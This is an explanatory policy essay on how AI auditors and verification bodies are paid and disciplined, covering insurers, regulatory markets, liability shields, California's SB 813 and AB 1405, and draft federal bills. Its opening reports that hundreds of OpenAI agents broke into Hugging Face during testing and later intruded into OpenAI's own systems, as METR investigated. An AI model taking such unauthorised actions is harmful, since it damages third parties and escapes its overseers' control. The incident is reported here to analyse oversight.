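Access can influence an evaluator as much as money can. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

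OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models worth about $400,000. The investigators originally had two days on the premises. OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits after they pointed out gaps in the data. It also gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records.

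OpenAI's agreement with METR limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. It excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the agreement's terms. OpenAI let METR quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version had over 100. METR negotiated one sensible protection, a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

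METR's report found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so OpenAI's goodwill didn't stop METR from publishing an unflattering finding. But METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

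METR's second worry is harder to solve than financial self-interest. Even an evaluator that takes no money and cares only about safety has a reason to be gentle, because after a harsh report the developer might not let anyone investigate the next incident. A conflict-of-interest policy can't remove that reason, but a legal right to access can. The Illinois law at least entitles auditors to the material they need.

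Better technology can reduce a developer's influence over the tests. In a pilot by Google and AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, Google couldn't see the evaluator's test questions, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This prevents a developer from preparing its model for the questions, but the developer can still decide whether to invite the evaluator again.

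### Other people who could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer: insurers, a regulator-run pool, an industry levy, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or a mixture. They find insurers and regulators particularly promising but endorse no model, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. The table compares what an auditor could expect from each, assuming nobody inspects its work.

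| Who pays | Auditor finds a danger | Auditor misses a danger | Developer is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Fee, but may lose the contract | Fee and probably a renewal | Fee and probably a renewal |
| Donors | Attention and perhaps more donations, but may lose access | Donations, unless the miss comes out | Donations, but little to show for them |
| A regulator's pool | Fixed fee | Fixed fee | Fixed fee |
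| An industry levy | Fixed fee, but the industry may want somebody else next time | Fixed fee | Fixed fee |
| Business customers | Fee and more demand for its reports | Fee, until customers suffer harm | Fee, while customers still want reassurance |
| An insurer | Fee and probably a renewal | Fee, until the claims arrive | Fee and probably a renewal |

Paying auditors from a pool run by the regulator removes their reason to please the developer. But the fee is fixed, so, like the flat payment in the basic model, it gives them no reason to work hard. Gujarat therefore combined its central pool with back-checks of the auditors' work.

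A levy on developers could fund audits, but it would leave open who spends the money. If the levy were 0.1% of revenue, the smallest developer under the Illinois law would pay $500,000 a year, slightly more than the value of the computing that METR used in six days. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, started with help from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. No single developer could then threaten an auditor's income. But if the companies chose the auditors together, they would share an interest in picking undemanding ones, so someone else should choose.

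Business customers want accurate reports because they suffer when a product fails, but each would rather read a report that another customer paid for. One common explanation for why rating agencies stopped charging investors is that photocopiers made ratings too easy to share. Customers also have little reason to pay for tests of dangers that would mostly hurt other people, such as a model's ability to help with a biological attack.

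Donors don't need the developer to succeed, and they can pay for research that no customer would buy. But a dramatic finding attracts more attention than a careful report that found no problems, so an evaluator that depends on donors may have a mild incentive to find fault with the developer.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers the harm an AI system does to others loses money if it misjudges the risk in either direction. If it underestimates the risk a developer poses, the premium won't cover the claims, and if it overestimates the risk, it charges too much and loses the business to a competitor.

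Suppose an insurer's claims average 1 a year from a safe developer and 10 from an unsafe one, and a proper audit costs 1. If the developer is conditional, meaning it behaves safely only under a good auditor, the audit saves the insurer 9 in claims. The insurer benefits even though the audit finds nothing, so it has a reason to pay for deterrence.

Insurers have less reason to pay for audits if audits don't change how developers behave, because an audit then only helps set the premium. If 10% of developers are unsafe and an audit detects 60% of those, it saves the insurer an average of 0.54, which is less than the audit costs. If fewer than 19% of developers are unsafe, the insurer does better to skip the audits and charge everyone an average premium.

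The insurer also has to get good work from the auditor it hires. Common faults produce enough claims to show which auditors are careless, but for rare disasters the insurer can judge auditors little better than a government can.

An insurer has no financial reason to estimate damage accurately beyond the most it can be made to pay. Suppose a policy covers damage up to $1 billion. One danger has a 1% chance per year of causing $1 billion in damage, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. Another has a 0.1% chance per year of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the limit reduces the insurer's expected payment to $1 million. The insurer therefore has ten times as much reason to look for the first danger, even though the second has a hundred times the expected damage.

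Removing the limit from the policy wouldn't help much, because a bankrupt insurer can't pay either. AI makes bankruptcy more likely, since thousands of businesses may rely on the same model and a single flaw could lead them all to file claims in the same week. Some insurers would prefer to exclude AI risks, which would leave them with no stake. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, and to require the developers they buy from to carry explicit AI coverage.

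Mandatory coverage would give insurers a reason to look for the risks of ordinary accidents, but the search for catastrophic dangers would still need other funding. A levy could supply it if the fund paid specifically for those searches and had their quality checked.

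## Licensed private regulators and California's verification law

A government that licenses an auditor can revoke the licence, even when developers pay all of the auditor's fees. An auditor that expects to earn money from its licence for years therefore has an incentive to be careful, which a flat fee doesn't provide. This incentive is stronger when the licence is worth more and when a careless auditor is more likely to lose it.

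### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, build a whole system of AI regulation on licences. They first proposed it in a 2019 preprint. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the system would cover.) They argue that governments can't write technical rules for AI quickly enough. Leaving the rules to industry standards bodies doesn't solve this, because many of the choices are political, such as what counts as a fair hiring algorithm, and those bodies don't answer to voters. Hadfield and Clark would therefore divide the work:

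1. The government decides what regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, if they can show that their methods achieve this.
3. Every developer must buy the services of one of them, but may choose which one and may switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and, if the government authorises it, fines them.
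5. The government checks the results and suspends, restricts or revokes the licences of regulators that fail.

A private regulator keeps what is left of its fee after costs, so it gains by finding cheaper ways to meet the government's target. Hadfield and Clark see this as the main attraction. They want investors to fund tools for regulating AI, much as investors already fund AI itself, and they don't expect governments to build such tools. They also expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the licence fixes the quality. That is true only if the government notices when quality slips, because otherwise the cheapest way for a regulator to appear to meet the target is to stop looking for problems.

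One private regulator could hold licences from several governments, each with its own targets. A developer that operates worldwide could then deal with one or two regulators instead of dozens. The regulator would also have more to lose, since a scandal in one country might lead others to withdraw their licences.

### Disasters that haven't happened yet

A government can judge a private regulator by results if accidents are common. If cars under one regulator crash 150 times a year and similar cars under another crash 100 times, something is probably wrong with the first. Rare disasters are much less informative. Suppose a good regulator's clients cause a disaster in 1% of years and a lax regulator's clients in 5%. After ten years the lax regulator still has a 60% chance of a clean record, compared with 90% for the good one.

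Hadfield and Clark's example for the most advanced models is the risk that somebody uses one to make a biological weapon. They propose that a group of experts decide whether a testing company's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to such misuse, and re-examine the company regularly. This is sensible, but the experts would be judging methods rather than outcomes such as attacks, so much of the technical work would return to the government. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need their own technical staff.

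### Protection from lawsuits as the reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes licensed private regulators, but developers could choose whether to join. Those that joined would submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue them for harm that users cause by misusing their models. For instance, if a criminal used a certified chatbot to write malware, the victims would have no claim against its developer.

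The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. It would therefore not have protected OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during the company's own testing.

Ball argues that electricity and telephone companies aren't liable when customers misuse their services, and that AI will be just as fundamental. Without similar protection from liability, judges and juries with no special expertise would set the first safety standards case by case. But the threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to prevent misuse. If the private regulator's standards were weak, the public would lose that deterrent and get little in return. Ball suggests milder versions, such as protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage. That limit seems worth having because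 it would leave developers liable for the most damaging misuse.

### The race to the laxest regulator

The main objection to both proposals is that developers would choose the least demanding regulator. Strict regulators would lose clients, and the rest would relax their standards to keep theirs. Auditors paid by their clients face the same temptation, but a private regulator also writes the requirements, so it can be lenient without filing a false report.

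Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on the threat that a regulator could lose its licence. They add that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one that cheats, since they could win its clients. A government that now has to watch 1,000 companies would only have to watch five or ten regulators.

The last reply doesn't help much with the most advanced AI, which may have only five or ten developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers can't sustain a competitive market of regulators. A small number of regulators might also find it more profitable to keep quiet about each other than to compete.

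Two earlier failures support the objection. Credit rating agencies misjudged risks before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own 737 MAX, two of which then crashed. Hadfield and Clark blame poor government oversight in both cases, saying that the rating agencies had no formal supervision and that the aviation regulator's oversight was badly underfunded. Their explanation is fair, but whatever led governments to neglect those overseers could lead them to neglect AI regulators too. Hadfield and Clark admit that their model can't create the political will to regulate.

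Ball proposes that if the government revokes a private regulator's licence, all of its clients lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. A developer would then want to avoid a lax regulator, because another client's disaster could end the developer's own protection.

The deterrent grows with the number of clients. Suppose each client of a lax regulator has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster that makes the regulator lose its licence. Suppose also that a developer saves 5 a year by choosing this regulator over a strict one, and that losing the protection would cost it 40.

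| Clients of the lax regulator | Chance per year of losing the licence | Expected loss for each client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 10% | 3.8 |
| 7 | 13% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 18% | 7.3 |

With these numbers, companies no longer benefit from choosing the lax regulator once it has seven clients. If only five companies develop the most advanced models, all five could use it and still benefit. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the rule a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, so a merely mediocre regulator would probably keep its licence.

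### How SB 813 changed

California's SB 813 originally resembled Ball's proposal. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. Under the 2025 version, private bodies would have certified AI systems, giving developers a legal presumption in their favour in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

A Senate committee shelved SB 813 in May 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). The bill returned in January 2026 with a plan for a state commission. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the commission would have designated independent verification organizations (IVOs) to certify AI models.

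By summer, the bill called for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists a July amendment under which an audit would be relevant evidence in court but would not settle the case. The final version kept that clause but dropped the commission and its standards. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on August 30, and nobody in the Senate voted against it.

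SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, provides credentials for auditors, not for AI systems. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Newsom has since ordered the agency to meet some of the deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405 about a year early, according to Mondaq.

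An IVO has to employ people with enough technical expertise and remain free of the control of the companies it assesses. It may charge those companies a market rate, but no payment may depend on the results. The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
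- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

Missing a danger isn't on the list, so a miss would matter only if it revealed a failing that is. This is fair to careful auditors who were unlucky, but it makes it easier for careless ones to claim bad luck.

### The register of auditors

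The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, auditors must be on the register to sell audits of a company's AI controls under California law. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, forbids auditors to assess their own work or to use staff who had a major role in the audited work at the company within the previous 12 months. Auditors must also state what they couldn't examine and keep their evidence for ten years.

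An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company can therefore write a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the law protects the auditor's employees when they do. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

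Under both laws, auditors give their reports on AI systems to the company that paid for the audit and don't have to send them to the state. IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature each year, but on their methods, funding and governance, not their findings. The agency therefore depends heavily on complaints to learn about poor audits.

### What a verification body earns

The fee rule rules out both bounties for finding danger and success fees for finding none. An IVO therefore has no direct financial reason to invent a fault or hide one, but it also earns the same fee whether it searches carefully or not. No government payment is at stake either, so under SB 813 the only thing a careless IVO can lose is its designation. (If it is also a registered auditor, it can lose its registration and may face the attorney general.)

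Suppose the fee leaves an IVO with 1.2 after a poor audit, and a good audit costs 1 more.

| Developer | After a good audit | After a poor audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.2 | 1.2, and removal only if somebody examines the work |
| Unsafe | 0.2, but the client may leave | 1.2, and removal if the miss surfaces and the agency blames the IVO |

By the same reasoning as in Becker and Stigler's condition for officials' salaries, good work pays if

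chance of removal × future profits from designation > extra cost of a good audit

If each poor audit carries a 5% risk of removal, future profits must exceed 1 / 0.05, or 20. At 0.2 per good audit, that is the profit from 100 future audits. An IVO that audited five developers once a year would need 20 years to complete them.

A higher fee would help here, although it made no difference under a flat payment with no risk of removal. If an IVO earned 1 per good audit, it would need only 20 future audits. But competition between IVOs lowers fees, which makes a designation less valuable. Hadfield and Clark count on competition to improve private regulators and on revocation to discipline them, but too much competition weakens the threat of revocation. They suggest limits on market share to prevent monopoly. A government might also need to limit the number of licences so that each one is worth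 keeping.

The threat of losing the credential deters carelessness only to the extent that an auditor's future profits depend on it. An auditor without the credential can still sell audits in California if it is on the register. If an auditor expected to earn 30 in future with the credential and 15 without it, losing the credential through carelessness would cost it only 15, which is less than the 20 required to deter it.

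The condition also omits the profits an IVO loses when a client leaves after an unfavorable report. Suppose an IVO expects total future profits of 20 from five equally valuable clients, and one would leave if it reported honestly. The IVO would lose 4 in addition to the 1 that a good audit costs, so the risk of removal would have to exceed 25% for honesty to be more profitable.

The 5% risk of removal is also unlikely to stay constant. A poor audit of an unsafe developer might carry a 20% risk, because an accident could expose it, and a poor audit of a safe developer only 1%. The future profits required would then be 5 and 100, respectively. Vigilant pay has the same weakness. Voluntary use makes the problem worse, because developers with something to hide can decline to hire an IVO.

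### What a developer gains

Hiring an IVO may reassure a developer's customers and investors, but the direct legal benefit is small. If someone sues the developer over harm from its AI, having had an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

An example with invented numbers shows how much the change from the 2025 version could matter. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of being sued over damage of 1,000, and would lose half of such cases if it had not been audited.

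| Effect of the audit in court | Chance of losing the case | Expected loss per year | Legal value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| Relevant evidence, as in the enacted law | 45% | 9 | 1 |
| Presumption in the developer's favour | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| Complete protection | 0% | 0 | 10 |

If an audit costs 3, the legal benefit alone would justify buying one in the last two rows but not under the enacted law. An audit could even hurt a developer in court. If the report describes a danger that the developer then ignored, the victims' lawyers would want to show it to the jury. Developers that already suspect a problem therefore have a reason not to buy an audit.

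Because California's law offers a weaker legal benefit, developers have less reason to pay for a certificate they don't deserve or to seek out the laxest regulator. But the weaker benefit also lowers demand for audits, which makes a regulator's designation less valuable and the threat of losing it a weaker deterrent.

### Bringing the law closer to vigilant pay

The cheapest improvement would be to catch more poor audits. If the agency received full reports and reinspected a random sample, the risk of removal for a poor audit might rise from 5% to 20%, and the future profits required would fall from 20 to 5. Like the PCAOB's inspections of accounting firms, this would work even if all the clients were safe, but the agency would need standards for what a good audit includes. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that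 Newsom appointed a group of experts to consider such standards and asked for its recommendations in November.

California could also give IVOs more to lose by paying them a retainer that it withdraws after a careless miss, or by requiring each to leave a deposit with the state that it would forfeit in the same case. With a 5% risk and future profits of 8, a deposit of just over 12 would make up the difference. The state would have to distinguish careless misses from unlucky ones, or good auditors would refuse to risk their money.

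The fee rule might prohibit vigilant payments, because it forbids an IVO to accept terms that make any payment depend on the results of its assessment. A vigilant payment depends on whether the result was right, not on whether it was favourable, but a strict reading of the rule could still cover it. A reward for finding planted faults seems even more likely to break the rule. The legislature could settle this by exempting government payments for accuracy.

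The law already helps with one requirement of vigilant pay, that developers can see how good their overseer is. IVOs must summarise their methods every year, although they can redact trade secrets and security details. The summaries would be more useful if IVOs also had to report staff numbers and the hours spent on each audit.

### Supporters and opponents

In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented it as California taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so. He also described the framework as voluntary, so its effect depends on companies choosing to use it.

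Most of the other arguments on record concern the July version, which included the commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set them out. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked having a permanent body that could update standards, because technical rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised having the state choose the goals and independent experts verify the results, which is essentially Hadfield and Clark's model without compulsory purchase.

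The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned of a patchwork of state rules, citing a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Virginia's 2026 act orders a study but doesn't create verification bodies.

Dropping the commission addressed the Chamber's complaint, but it also removed the permanent standard-setter that the Alliance had praised. Under the final law, the agency instead identifies existing standards with help from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology best, but their employers would benefit from easy standards. Competition between the companies doesn't solve this problem, because a weak test could save all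 of them money.

Another critic, Miranda Bogen of the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. A paper she co-wrote also warns about capture, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Her first concern applies to SB 813, which gives an IVO no power to make a developer fix anything.

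### Federal bills that would require audits

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. Large developers of the most advanced AI would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, receive their results and revoke licences for violations.

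| Scheme | Must developers take part? | What a developer gains | What a careless overseer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Compliance with the law | Its licence |
| Private governance with legal protection | No | Protection from suits over users' misuse | Its licence, and with it the clients' protection |
| SB 813 as enacted | No | Evidence that may help in court | Its designation |
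| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, if large | Compliance with the law | Its licence |

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The same two representatives are behind the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI endorsed the act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed independent audits before release in October, but senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

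Compulsory audits would guarantee demand, which would make a licence more valuable and give a careless IVO more to lose. They would also bring in the unsafe developers that now have every reason to stay away, so a careless IVO could miss more problems. But under the June draft each developer could still choose its own IVO, so compulsory audits alone would not stop developers from looking for the most lenient one.
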